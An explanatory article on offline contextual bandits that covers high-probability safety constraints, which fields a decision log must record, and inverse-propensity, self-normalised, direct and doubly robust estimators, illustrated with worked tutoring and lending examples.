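# Offline contextual bandits: records of context, action and reward as the data for safety constraints

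## The offline contextual bandit problem

In an offline contextual bandit problem, a learner must find a good decision rule from a fixed log of past decisions. Each record in the log holds what the decision-maker knew about a case (the context), what it did (the action) and how well the case turned out (the reward). The learner, normally a computer program, cannot try out actions itself, so it must use the log alone to choose a rule for new cases. Hospitals, lenders and schools all keep such logs. Besides a high average reward, they usually want grounds to believe, before anyone uses the new rule, that it will not do harm, and a safety constraint states that requirement.

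Suppose an online service gives every new student one of two tutorials, a text or a video, and then a short test. The context, x, is what the service knows about the student before choosing a tutorial, which in this example is only whether the student is a beginner. The action, a, is the tutorial, and the reward, r, is the share of test questions the student gets right. A policy, π, gives the probability π(a|x) of each action a in each context x. Flipping a coin for every student is a policy, with π(video|x) = 1/2 for every x. Giving beginners the video and everyone else the text is also a policy, with probabilities that are all 0 or 1.

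The usual score for a policy is its expected reward, which is the average over the contexts that occur, the actions the policy picks and the randomness in the reward.

v(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) E[r | x, a]

Suppose 60% of students are beginners. Beginners score 0.5 on average after the text and 0.6 after the video, while other students average 0.8 after the text and 0.7 after the video. Choosing the tutorial by coin flip then gives an expected reward of 0.63. Showing everyone the video gives 0.64, and showing beginners the video and everyone else the text gives 0.68.

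The service has only the log, not these averages. Each student in the log took one tutorial, so nobody finds out how a student who read the text would have done with the video. The problem is called a "bandit" problem because a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") likewise sees only what the machine he played paid out.

### What the problem assumes

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, describe a single round in three steps. The world produces a context, the policy picks an action after seeing it, and the world produces a reward that depends on both. The probability of a whole record is the product of the three:

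p(x) · π(a|x) · p(r|x, a)

Changing the policy changes only the middle factor, which is why a log from one policy can be used to learn about another.

The product form rests on rather strong assumptions. Contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, and the students who arrive after the new policy goes live come from that distribution too. Each case gets one action, which does not affect later contexts. The reward depends only on the current context and action, so one student's tutorial has no effect on another student's score. Real logs violate each of these assumptions in ways that the log itself may not show. The assumptions about the logging policy, which made the recorded decisions, can be weaker. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) allows it to change over time in response to earlier records, and a fixed logging policy is a special case.

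The last assumption, that an action does not affect later contexts, separates bandits from reinforcement learning in general, where early decisions can affect later ones. This assumption is questionable in teaching. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, studied the hints and explanations that an online tutor shows after a wrong answer. The help that most improved a student's second attempt was not always the most useful for later questions. A bandit does not model such delayed effects, so the designer has to include them in the reward, for instance by measuring how the whole practice session went.

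### A closed log

The problem is offline because the learner has a fixed set of records and cannot collect more. Liao and colleagues give the standard reasons for working this way: experimenting on the real system may be costly, slow or unsafe. They name healthcare as a leading application. A doctor cannot give patients random insulin doses to find out which are dangerous. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and loses money on every wrong guess. A school cannot rerun a pupil's year to try something different.

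Teaching is the weakest of these cases. Schmucker and colleagues began offline, with more than 23.8 million requests for help from a million students of CK-12, a non-profit that runs free online courses. They then tested their learned policy live against a random one in over 166,000 practice sessions, and the learned policy improved outcomes. A poor hint does a student little harm and the result comes back in minutes, so there was no strong reason to stay offline. The closed log fits teaching better when the action is a whole course. The study also found that tailoring the hint to the student often added too little to beat giving everyone the best single hint. The policy may therefore not need context, but a constraint can still need it if it covers how different students fare.

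An online bandit learner, by contrast, chooses what to try next and learns from the result. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) point out in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* that even a good online learner has no guaranteed level of performance while it learns, least of all at the start, when it experiments most. Their algorithm requires that, at every round, the total expected reward so far stay above a fixed fraction of what the company's current policy would have earned. The learner plays the action it favours only if this holds under the worst assumptions compatible with its data, and otherwise does what the current policy would do. An offline learner needs no such check while it learns, because it can do harm only once someone uses the policy it returns.

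### A constraint on the algorithm

Let g be a number computed for a policy, set up so that the policy counts as safe when g is zero or less. If the tutoring service will accept a dropout rate of at most 5%, then g is the policy's dropout rate minus 5%. Nobody knows g exactly for a policy that nobody has run. The log supports an estimate, and an unlucky log supports a misleading one. So the constraint takes this form:

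Pr( g(policy returned) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ, the failure probability, is the largest chance the user accepts that the algorithm returns a policy with g above zero.

The "Pr" refers to randomness in the log, and therefore in the policy the algorithm returns. Any particular policy either keeps dropout at or below 5% or it doesn't. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), who set out the general form in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*), state that the data are the only source of randomness. On their reading, if we collected many complete data sets and ran the algorithm on each, we would expect at most roughly 100δ% of the results to violate the constraint.

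So δ limits how often the algorithm errs, not how many people come to harm. If 1,000 services like this one each used δ = 0.05 with their own logs, on average at most 50 would end up with a policy whose dropout rate is above 5%. In the others, up to one student in twenty may still drop out, because the constraint permits it. Where the rate does exceed 5%, the constraint does not limit how far above it goes. Thomas and colleagues make the distinction with a program that classifies tumours. The user might allow it to miss a malignant tumour with probability 0.1%, and δ is then the separate probability that the training data lead to a classifier that breaks that limit.

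The algorithm may return No Solution Found when no policy passes its check, and the framework defines that output as safe. The failure rate is therefore a share of all logs, including those that yielded no policy. If only 100 of the 1,000 services got a policy and 50 of those policies were bad, half of the policies in use would be bad and the constraint would still hold. A sensible algorithm should do much better, but the constraint alone does not rule out this outcome.

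Thomas and colleagues constrain the algorithm rather than requiring each candidate policy to be safe with probability 1 − δ, because a fixed policy is safe with probability 0 or 1. They also rejected letting the algorithm choose freely among all policies judged safe from the data. If each judgment can be wrong with probability δ, the chance that the chosen policy is unsafe can grow with the number of candidates, up to δ times that number. At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 with twenty candidates, so it no longer guarantees any level of safety. Requiring certainty would not work either, because an algorithm that had to be certain could never act, according to the group's website, UMass's *AI Safety*.

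Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that meets such constraints Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, the character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who works with probabilities, whereas Asimov's robots had absolute laws. The name appeared before the *Science* paper, in the preprint *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). Reinforcement learning methods from before the preprint could already guarantee, with high probability, that they would not lower the reward. Thomas and colleagues treat these as Seldonian algorithms that can handle only one definition of misbehaviour. They added the option for users to supply g themselves, without having to know its value for any policy. They concede that the framework does nothing about harms the user never thought of.

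Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, brought the constraint to contextual bandits in the same year. They introduced an algorithm called RobinHood and proved that it returns an unfair policy with probability no greater than the user's threshold. They presented the work as a contribution to fairness. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, thought it emphasised fairness too much, because the method makes a model satisfy statistical properties, and fairness measures are examples of such properties. The reviewer had a point, and this generality is a strength of the method, since the inequality does not depend on what g measures.

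### Three things called safety

Because g is left open, a "safe" policy can mean different things in different papers. Three meanings are common, and a policy can satisfy one and fail another. In the tutoring example, suppose each record also includes a cost, a measure of harm separate from the reward, and that this cost is whether the student drops out. Among beginners, 12% drop out after the text and 6% after the video. Among the others, 2% drop out after the text and 7% after the video.

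| Meaning of "safe" | g | Tutorial matched to student | Video for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit: at most 5% drop out | dropout rate − 5% | −0.6 points: safe | +1.4 points: unsafe |
| No loss: at least as good as the current coin flip | 0.63 − expected reward | −0.05: safe | −0.01: safe |
| Group limit: average scores of beginners and others differ by at most 0.15 | score gap − 0.15 | +0.05: unsafe | −0.05: safe |

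An absolute limit is the simplest of the three, but it can apply either to the average over all students or to each context separately. The matched policy has a dropout rate of 4.4% overall but 6% among beginners. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), a paper on online bandits, contrasts a limit on average cost, which a policy may exceed in some contexts, with a limit that applies in every context. Its per-context measure adds up only the excesses, so a student well under the limit cannot offset one who is over it. The per-context limit requires that every context have some action that keeps the expected cost below the limit by some margin, and no action does this for beginners here. An absolute limit can also be broken when the algorithm returns No Solution Found. A service that then carries on with the coin flip, under which 7.2% of students drop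 out, exceeds its own limit even though the algorithm's guarantee holds.

"No loss" avoids that problem because it judges the new policy against the fallback. Kazerouni and colleagues, for example, define safety as performing at least as well as a baseline. The comparison can also cover outcomes other than reward, and *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) separates constraints on those outcomes from constraints on the reward. In the diabetes example of Thomas and colleagues, the new insulin policy must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than it was under the doctor's initial policy. The weakness of this standard is that if the current policy does a lot of harm, a new policy that does just as much still counts as safe.

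The third kind of constraint limits differences between groups. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) explains that a policy optimized only for reward can create or widen gaps in who benefits. That paper is about gaps in reward, whereas much earlier work on fair bandits looked at which actions get chosen and how often, so a "group fairness" constraint has to specify what is being compared. Limiting a gap also does not set a minimum reward for any group. In the table, video for everyone passes the group test and the matched policy fails it, but beginners score 0.6 under both. The gap closes under video for everyone only because the other students do worse.

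A service can impose three constraints, each with its own δ, to get all three kinds of protection. Each guarantee then holds separately, so with δ = 0.05 for each, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 15%. A user who needs all three to hold at once has to combine the constraints into a single g.

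## What one record contains and what a constraint reads from it

The algorithm has to work out g from records, whatever g measures, so a user can only impose constraints that the records support. The basic record contains a context, an action and a reward. The algorithm needs the context to look up how likely a new policy would have been to take the same action, because a policy's probabilities depend on the context. It needs the action to identify which tutorial to credit for a good score, and the reward is the score itself.

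### One outcome per record

In ordinary supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the right answer. A program that learns to classify tumours, for instance, trains on scans that doctors have already labelled. If the label is "malignant", then "malignant" is right and "benign" is wrong, whichever the program guessed. *Learning from eXtreme Bandit Feedback* (2020) points out that a label lets the learner assess the actions it did not choose as well as the one it chose. A bandit record, like those in the tutoring log, holds only the outcome of the action taken.

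*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) contrasts supervised learning, where the loss function is known and the loss of any prediction can be computed, with bandit feedback, which gives the loss only for the predictions in the log. Its motivating applications are search engines, advertising and news recommenders. A news recommender's log might hold a description of the user, the list of articles the system recommended, and how many of them the user read. Prompts, a language model's responses and users' ratings have the same form. Such a log over-represents whatever the old system favoured and lacks feedback on everything else. Each record holds the outcome of only one action, so the gap grows with the number of actions. A record is missing one outcome if there are two tutorials to choose from, and 999 if there are a thousand.

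Swaminathan and Joachims note that fitting a model to predict the missing outcomes, then treating the completed log as supervised data, is known to generalise poorly. This approach suits a safety constraint even less, because the guarantee would depend on the model's predictions for actions that the log hardly covers.

### Independent units

Reinforcement learning needs a larger unit than the triple. If a tutor teaches each student over twenty lessons, the third lesson depends on how the first two went, so the twenty lessons are not twenty separate pieces of evidence. The Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for running Seldonian algorithms, therefore takes whole episodes as its data. Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial H* defines the history of one episode as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards:

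H = (O₀, A₀, R₀, O₁, A₁, R₁, …)

A bandit record is an episode that ends after one step. In longer episodes, the steps may depend on one another, but the episodes must be statistically independent. In the tutorial's example, a program moves around a 3×3 grid and the log holds 1,000 episodes, which count as 1,000 data points however many moves each episode contains.

The independence matters because each unit yields a separate estimate, and errors cancel in an average only to the extent that they are unrelated. Confidence bounds therefore depend on the number of units. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for learning policies from past experiments, uses a bound whose main error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so halving that term takes four times as many records. If each student's lessons all go much the same way, 20,000 lessons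 from 1,000 students carry little more information than one lesson from each. An analyst who enters n = 20,000 nevertheless gets an error term about 4.5 times smaller than with n = 1,000, and the resulting bound will fail more often than its stated failure probability δ.

This mistake is easy to make with real logs. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a lending platform with 311,200 loan applications. About 38% of the applicants had applied more than once, averaging 4.21 applications each, which implies only about 139,000 different people. The platform approved 37% of first applications but 49% of later ones. The difference may only reflect who comes back, but it may also mean that earlier decisions affected later ones. In that case, the proper unit is an applicant's whole history. To keep the bandit form, an analyst can use one application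 per person, but this discards more than half of the data.

### A log of ten records

A smaller version of the tutoring service produces a log short enough to print. It offers two tutorials, A and B. The reward is 1 if the student passes the test and 0 otherwise, and the cost is 1 if the student drops out.

| Record | Context | Action | Reward (pass) | Cost (dropout) | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
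| 1 | beginner | A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | beginner | A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | beginner | A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | beginner | A | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | beginner | B | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | beginner | B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | advanced | A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | advanced | A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | advanced | B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | advanced | B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column holds the propensity, the probability that the logging policy chose the recorded action. For beginners, the logging policy chose A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. For advanced students, it chose each with probability 0.5. The service is considering a candidate policy that gives beginners A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, and treats advanced students as before. The service will accept a dropout rate of at most 0.2, so g is the candidate's expected dropout rate minus 0.2.

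Two of the ten students dropped out under the logging policy, a rate of 0.2. The candidate policy would give beginners tutorial B three times as often, and one of the two beginners who took B dropped out. An estimate of the candidate's dropout rate therefore has to correct for the difference between the two policies.

### Fields beyond the triple

The correction requires the propensity, which a record of only context, action and reward lacks. Estimating it from the log is risky. Four of the six beginners got A, so an analyst without the last column would estimate the propensity of A as 0.67 instead of 0.8, and of B as 0.33 instead of 0.2. Swaminathan and Joachims have the logging system save the propensity when it acts. The Seldonian Toolkit also requires a probability for every logged action, though the log may come from several past policies. Its algorithms can therefore improve on existing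 policies but cannot create an application's first policy.

Cho and colleagues don't use stored propensities, because their data come from an experiment and they know the rule that assigned the treatments. A known rule can replace a stored propensity as long as the record includes everything the rule used. If the logging system also used the time of day and nobody stored it, or if someone changed the rule halfway through and nobody noted when, the propensity has to have been saved when the action was chosen.

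The record also needs a separate field for the cost. Students 6 and 10 both took B and failed, but only student 6 dropped out, and a triple with the test result as its reward would not show the difference. If the service instead folded the cost into the reward by subtracting 1 for every dropout, enough extra passes could make up for any number of dropouts. A separate constraint is meant to rule out such trades.

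The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.dataset.Episode* object takes five inputs: observations, actions, rewards, action_probs and alt_rewards. Record 6 would have the observation "beginner", the action B, the reward 0, the action probability 0.2 and the alternative reward 1. The alternative rewards form a table with one column for each further reward function, so a service that also wants to limit complaints can record them in another column. The alternative rewards are optional, but the action probabilities are required.

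Cho and colleagues replace the single reward with a vector of outcomes. One is the goal, which the policy should raise, and others are guardrails, each of which must keep at least a chosen proportion of its value under a baseline policy. The baseline need not be the logging policy. In their main example, a technology company sends text messages to keep its users, with retention as the goal and the cost of the messages as a guardrail. The method treats higher values as better, so the tutoring service would have to record staying rather than dropping out. A single failure probability covers all the guardrails together.

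Adding outcomes to constrain widens the finite-sample bound only slightly. With 100 candidate policies and a failure probability of 5%, going from one guardrail to ten widens the bound's main error term by about 13%, if the outcomes are equally variable. But someone has to collect each outcome. If nobody recorded which students left, no later analysis can add the dropout column.

Group membership is sometimes part of the context, as in the ten-record log, but often it is not. A lender may want to compare how men and women fare while keeping sex out of the policy's inputs. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) lists the protected attribute separately from the features, so whoever checks the model has both but the model receives only the features. The limit on reward gaps in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual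 Bandits* also requires group membership. Episode has no input for it, so a user of the toolkit has to put it into the observation or keep it elsewhere.

### What a constraint reads

With these fields in place, constraints still differ in how much of the record they use, and some use things that no record contains.

The constraints that require the least data use only the contexts and the candidate policy. Suppose the service wants beginners and advanced students to get tutorial B at similar rates. This is a form of statistical parity, a common definition of fairness. The candidate policy gives B to beginners with probability 0.6 and to advanced students with probability 0.5, so the gap is 0.1. If the service tolerates a gap of 0.15, g is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 and the policy passes. If the policy's probabilities varied within a group, one would average them over that group's contexts. The only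 statistical uncertainty would then be whether those contexts are typical.

Such a constraint is easy to check because it doesn't depend on what happens to the students. The gap would still be 0.1 if every beginner who took B dropped out.

The limit on expected dropout uses the whole record: context, action, cost and propensity. The candidate policy might have given B to some of the beginners who got A, and nobody knows how they would have done. Because the constraint concerns an average, other students' outcomes can be used instead. Cho and colleagues define a policy's value by taking the mean outcome under each action in each context, weighting it by the policy's probability of that action, and then averaging over contexts. The outcomes of students 5 and 6 are the evidence on how B affects beginners, including those who got A.

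The substitution is valid only if, among students with the same context, the choice of tutorial was unrelated to how they would have fared. A tutor who kept struggling beginners away from B would break this condition. Support is also necessary, because if no beginner could have got B, nobody could stand in for the beginners who didn't. Both conditions hold in the ten-record log because the logging policy drew the tutorials at random with the stated probabilities, but the evidence on beginners who got B still comes from only two students. Limits on lost reward and on reward gaps between groups use the record in the same way, with the reward in place of the cost.

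Now suppose the service wants to limit the share of beginners whom B harms, meaning those who drop out after B but would have stayed after A. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this the fraction negatively affected. It depends on two outcomes for the same student, and every record holds one. Take the dropout rates of beginners in the log as if they were the true ones, one in four after A and one in two after B. At least two populations of beginners fit them:

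| Share of beginners who would … | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| stay after either tutorial | 50% | 25% |
| stay after A but drop out after B | 25% | 50% |
| stay after B but drop out after A | 0% | 25% |
| drop out after either tutorial | 25% | 0% |

In both populations 75% of beginners stay after A and 50% stay after B, so both produce the same log, apart from chance differences. Yet B harms a quarter of beginners in one population and half in the other. More records would not distinguish the two, and neither would a perfectly randomised experiment. Kallus proves that the data determine the share harmed by a change of policy only if, for almost every context, the two policies agree or one of the actions always has the same outcome. Advanced students would meet this condition if none of them ever dropped out after either tutorial, but four records cannot establish that. Where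 the condition fails, data can give only a range for the share harmed.

Constraints that sound alike can limit different things. "The new policy must not raise the dropout rate by more than five points" limits an average, and a log with the right fields can be used to test it. "The new policy must not drive out more than 5% of students" is most naturally read as a limit on the share of students who drop out but would otherwise have stayed. A policy can meet the first limit and break the second, because in the average, students it keeps from dropping out offset students it drives out. If a service's rules state the second constraint, testing the first is not enough.

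### Where refused loans belong

A lender may want the false-negative rate to be similar for men and women. This rate is the share of applicants who would have repaid but whom the policy refuses, out of all those who would have repaid. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the rate, like the share harmed by B, seems to depend on information that no record contains.

It is easier than that. The false-negative rate depends on only one outcome for each applicant, namely whether he would repay if he got the loan, and for approved applicants the log contains it. For refused applicants the lender can use the repayment rate of approved applicants with the same context. Write ρ(x) for the probability that an applicant with context x repays a loan if the lender grants it. Then

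false-negative rate of π = Σₓ p(x) π(refuse|x) ρ(x) / Σₓ p(x) ρ(x)

No term in this formula involves two outcomes for one person, so the false-negative rate belongs with expected dropout among the constraints that use the whole record. It depends on the same two conditions. The lender must have approved some applicants of every kind, and among applicants with the same recorded context, approval must be unrelated to who would repay. Coston and colleagues, who study this situation as "selective labels", explicitly assume the second condition.

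In lending, there is reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose 500 applicants have steady incomes and 500 have irregular ones. The lender approved 80% of the steady group, of whom 90% repaid, and 20% of the irregular group, of whom 60% repaid. If the refused applicants in each group would have repaid at the same rate as the approved ones, 750 of the 1,000 would have repaid and the lender refused 330 of them, a false-negative rate of 44%. But perhaps loan officers met the applicants with irregular incomes and approved the most convincing without recording why. If only 30% of the refused applicants in that group would have repaid, the false-negative rate is 33%, even though the lender's records are the same.

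The estimate gets much worse if the lender leaves out the applicants it refused. Coston and colleagues call this the "known good-bad" approach and warn that it can mislead badly, especially about fairness. In the example, this approach would put the false-negative rate of the lender's own policy at zero, because the lender approved everyone whose repayment is known.

Mansouri (2026) shows in *Hidden Tails* how little the records may establish without any assumption about the hidden cases. In his example, the outcomes are visible for a quarter of the population, and each of two predictors is wrong on half of those cases. The hidden outcomes alone determine which predictor has the lower average loss over the worst half of the whole population. If they are all zeros, one predictor scores 0.25 and the other 1, and if they are all ones, the scores swap. More records of the same kind would not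 settle the question, just as they do not settle what share of people B harms. Unlike in that case, however, a lender can obtain the missing repayment data.

*Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* describes a platform that approved every application without screening for three weeks and then observed who repaid. An applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it, so the lender knew the financial result of both approval and refusal for every applicant, which is as much as a supervised example provides. These records are enough to compute the false-negative rate of any lending policy on those applicants. They do not show how refusal affects an applicant, because the platform refused nobody during that period.

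## Theory: estimating a constraint for a policy that was never run

The dropout rate in the ten-record log is exactly the service's limit of 0.2, but that is the rate under the logging policy. The usual way to estimate the candidate policy's rate is to weight some records more heavily than others. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) proposed this in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* for surveys in which some units are more likely than others to be sampled. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* describes their estimate of a total, which divides each sampled value by the probability of sampling it and adds up the results.

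The same reasoning works for students and tutorials. A beginner had one chance in five of getting B, so each beginner who got it stands for five beginners. The candidate policy would give B to three of those five, so the record counts three times. This number is the importance weight:

w = π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

Here π is the candidate policy and π₀ the logging policy, so the denominator is the propensity.

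### Why the weights work

The expected cost under the candidate policy, C(π), has the same form as the expected reward, with the cost c in place of the reward:

C(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) E[c | x, a]

The log contains no students taught under π. But the average of w·c over the students taught under π₀ has the same expected value:

(1) E[w·c] = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a|x) · [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · E[c | x, a], over actions with π₀(a|x) > 0

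(2) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) E[c | x, a], over actions with π₀(a|x) > 0

(3) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) E[c | x, a], over all actions

(4) = C(π)

Line 1 writes out the average over the records that the logging policy produces. It assumes that a given tutorial has the same average effect on a given kind of student whichever policy chose it. Line 2 cancels π₀(a|x), which is valid only if the propensity stored in the log is the probability the logging policy really used. Line 3 adds the actions that the logging policy never took. These add zero if the candidate policy never takes them either, a condition called support. Without support, the estimate omits the harm those actions do.

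The estimate replaces the expected value with an average over the n records:

Ĉ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ

This is inverse propensity weighting. It is unbiased for a log of any size, so if the service could collect many logs of ten students each, the estimates would average out to C(π). The estimate from any one log can still be far from C(π).

For the ten records, the calculation is short.

| Records | Weight | Number | Sum of weights | Dropouts | Weighted dropouts |
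|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, A | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Beginner, B | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Advanced, A or B | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 10 | 12 | 2 | 3.5 |

The weighted dropout rate is 3.5/10 = 0.35, so the estimate of g is 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15. The candidate appears to break the limit by a wide margin, although it looks acceptable from the raw log. For a constraint on beginners alone, the service would divide by the six beginners and get 3.5/6, or 0.58.

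### One student decides the answer

Of the 3.5 weighted dropouts, student 6 accounts for 3. If that one student had stayed, the estimate would have been 0.05. This is the main weakness of the method. Its variance is

Var = (1/n) (E[w²c²] − C(π)²)

and because the weight enters squared, a few records with small propensities can dominate everything else. The further the candidate is from the logging policy, the worse this gets.

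The estimate also depends on which outcome the service records. If it had recorded staying instead of dropping out, the weighted staying rate would be 8.5/10 = 0.85, which implies a dropout rate of 0.15, and the candidate would pass with the same students and weights. Both estimates are unbiased, but they disagree because the weights in this log add up to 12 rather than 10, so the weighted students who stay and those who leave make up 120% of the class. Swaminathan and Joachims describe this defect in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015), along with a related one in which the estimate can fall outside the range of possible outcomes. If all six beginners had taken B and dropped out, the estimated dropout rate would have been 180%.

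Their remedy uses the fact that the weights average 1 in expectation. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Ĉ(π) = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ = 3.5/12 = 0.29

The result is a weighted average of observed outcomes, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The staying rate becomes 8.5/12 = 0.71, which agrees with a dropout rate of 0.29. The estimate is biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows. For an outcome like dropout in this example, the bias is downwards, which makes the policy more likely to be judged safe. This happens because logs that happen to contain many beginners on B have both more weighted dropouts and a larger sum of weights, so dividing by that sum lowers the highest estimates most.

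Normalising the weights usually lowers the variance but isn't guaranteed to. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reports simulations in which normalising reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made no real difference in others, and sometimes slightly increased it.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that there is a better use for the same fact about the weights. Their estimator subtracts a constant β from every cost before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

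Ĉ(π) = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(cᵢ − β)

Any β fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Setting β = 0 gives plain weighting, and β = 1 gives the version that counts students who stay. On the ten records the estimate equals 0.35 − 0.2β, so raising β from 0 to 1 lowers it from 0.35 to 0.15. Jeunen and Gupta derive the β that minimises the estimate's variance, which is the covariance of w and w·c divided by the variance of w. They also prove that, in large logs, self-normalising amounts to setting β equal to C(π), which is generally not the best value. They still call self-normalising a stable default for very small logs. Computing the best β from the same log introduces a small bias, which an analyst can remove by computing β on one part of the log and applying it to the rest.

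### Predicting the missing outcomes

The direct method avoids weights altogether. An analyst fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the cost of each action in each context, and averages its predictions over the actions the candidate policy would take:

Ĉ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a)

Suppose a model fitted to an earlier group of students predicts a dropout rate of 0.2 for beginners on A, 0.4 for beginners on B and 0 for advanced students. Under the candidate policy, a beginner's predicted rate is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.32. Six of the ten students are beginners, so the estimated dropout rate is 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.192 and the policy would pass.

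This estimate has low variance because, with the model fixed, neither the propensities nor chance differences in individual students' outcomes affect it. If student 6 had stayed, the estimate would be the same. Its bias is the average error of the model's predictions, and averaging over more records does not remove it. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) explain in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the analyst fits the model without reference to the candidate policy, so the model may be accurate mainly for actions that policy seldom chooses.

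Dudík and colleagues brought to this problem an older statistical technique that starts from the model and then uses the weighted records to correct it. The doubly robust estimate is

Ĉ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(cᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The first part is the direct method's estimate, 0.192. The second part is the weighted average of the model's errors on the students in the log. One of the four beginners given A dropped out, compared with a predicted total of 0.8 (0.2 each). The excess of 0.2, multiplied by the weight of 0.5, adds 0.1. Among beginners given B, there was one dropout compared with a predicted 0.8, and the excess of 0.2, multiplied by the weight of 3, adds 0.6. The advanced students add nothing. The correction is therefore 0.7/10 = 0.07, and the estimate is 0.192 + 0.07 = 0.262.

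"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the model's predictions are right. Dudík and colleagues give a more useful result for the ordinary case in which both are somewhat wrong. Let Δ be the error in the predicted cost, q̂ − q, and let ε be the relative error in the propensity, 1 − (true propensity / recorded propensity). Averaged over contexts and the candidate's actions, the biases are:

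- direct method: Δ
- inverse propensity weighting: −q·ε
- doubly robust: Δ·ε

The bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of two errors, which is smaller than either error when both are small. Suppose the true dropout rates of beginners are 0.25 after A and 0.5 after B, advanced students never drop out, and 60% of all students are beginners. The candidate's true dropout rate is then 0.24. Suppose also that the service stored propensities of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B when the real ones were 0.8 and 0.2. Plain weighting then has a bias of −0.032, the direct method −0.048, and the doubly robust estimate −0.006.

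The doubly robust estimate is still sensitive to chance because it contains the same weights. If student 6 had stayed, the estimate would have been −0.04, but a dropout rate cannot be negative.

### Why the estimates disagree

The four methods gave 0.35, 0.29, 0.192 and 0.262 for one policy and one log. There are two separate reasons.

One is the mix of students. With six beginners and a propensity of 0.2, the log would contain 1.2 beginners on B on average, but it contains two. Each counts three times, so plain weighting treats the data as if there were eight beginners in a class of ten. Self-normalising corrects the size of the class but not its composition, since beginners then make up 8/12, or 67%, instead of 60%. The direct method uses the actual 60%.

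The model accounts for the rest. If it had predicted the frequencies observed in the log, 0.25 and 0.5, the direct method would have given 0.24, and so would the doubly robust method, which would have had no errors to correct. The model's predictions were lower, so the direct method gives 0.192. The doubly robust method adds a correction to that figure, but the correction triples the error on B, so the estimate overshoots 0.24 and reaches 0.262.

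The best method depends on the size of the log. The table gives each method's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for a candidate whose true dropout rate is 0.24. It assumes the same true rates as above, accurate propensities and the same fixed model.

| Method | Estimate from the ten records | Bias | Typical error, 10 records | Typical error, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
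| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.35 | none | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.29 | −0.02 at 10 records, then vanishing | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| Direct method | 0.192 | −0.048 at any size | 0.07 | 0.048 |
| Doubly robust | 0.262 | none | 0.18 | 0.018 |

With ten records, the direct method is by far the most accurate. The typical errors of the other three methods are about as large as the limit, so none of them can show whether this candidate is safe. With a thousand records, the direct method is the least accurate. In about 94% of such logs its estimate would fall below 0.2, and an analyst who compared it with the limit would approve a policy that breaks the limit.

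### Comparisons on real data

Researchers usually test these estimators on classification data, where the right answer for every case is known. They keep only one outcome per case, as a bandit log does, estimate a classifier's error rate from those outcomes, and compare the estimate with the true rate. Dudík and colleagues did this with nine public data sets and a logging policy that chose uniformly at random. The direct method had large biases, up to 0.281, because its linear model fitted badly. The doubly robust estimate had a smaller typical error than plain weighting on seven of the data sets, tied on one and was very slightly worse on the other. On the two smallest data sets, with 214 and 336 cases, even the badly fitting direct method beat plain weighting, as in the table above.

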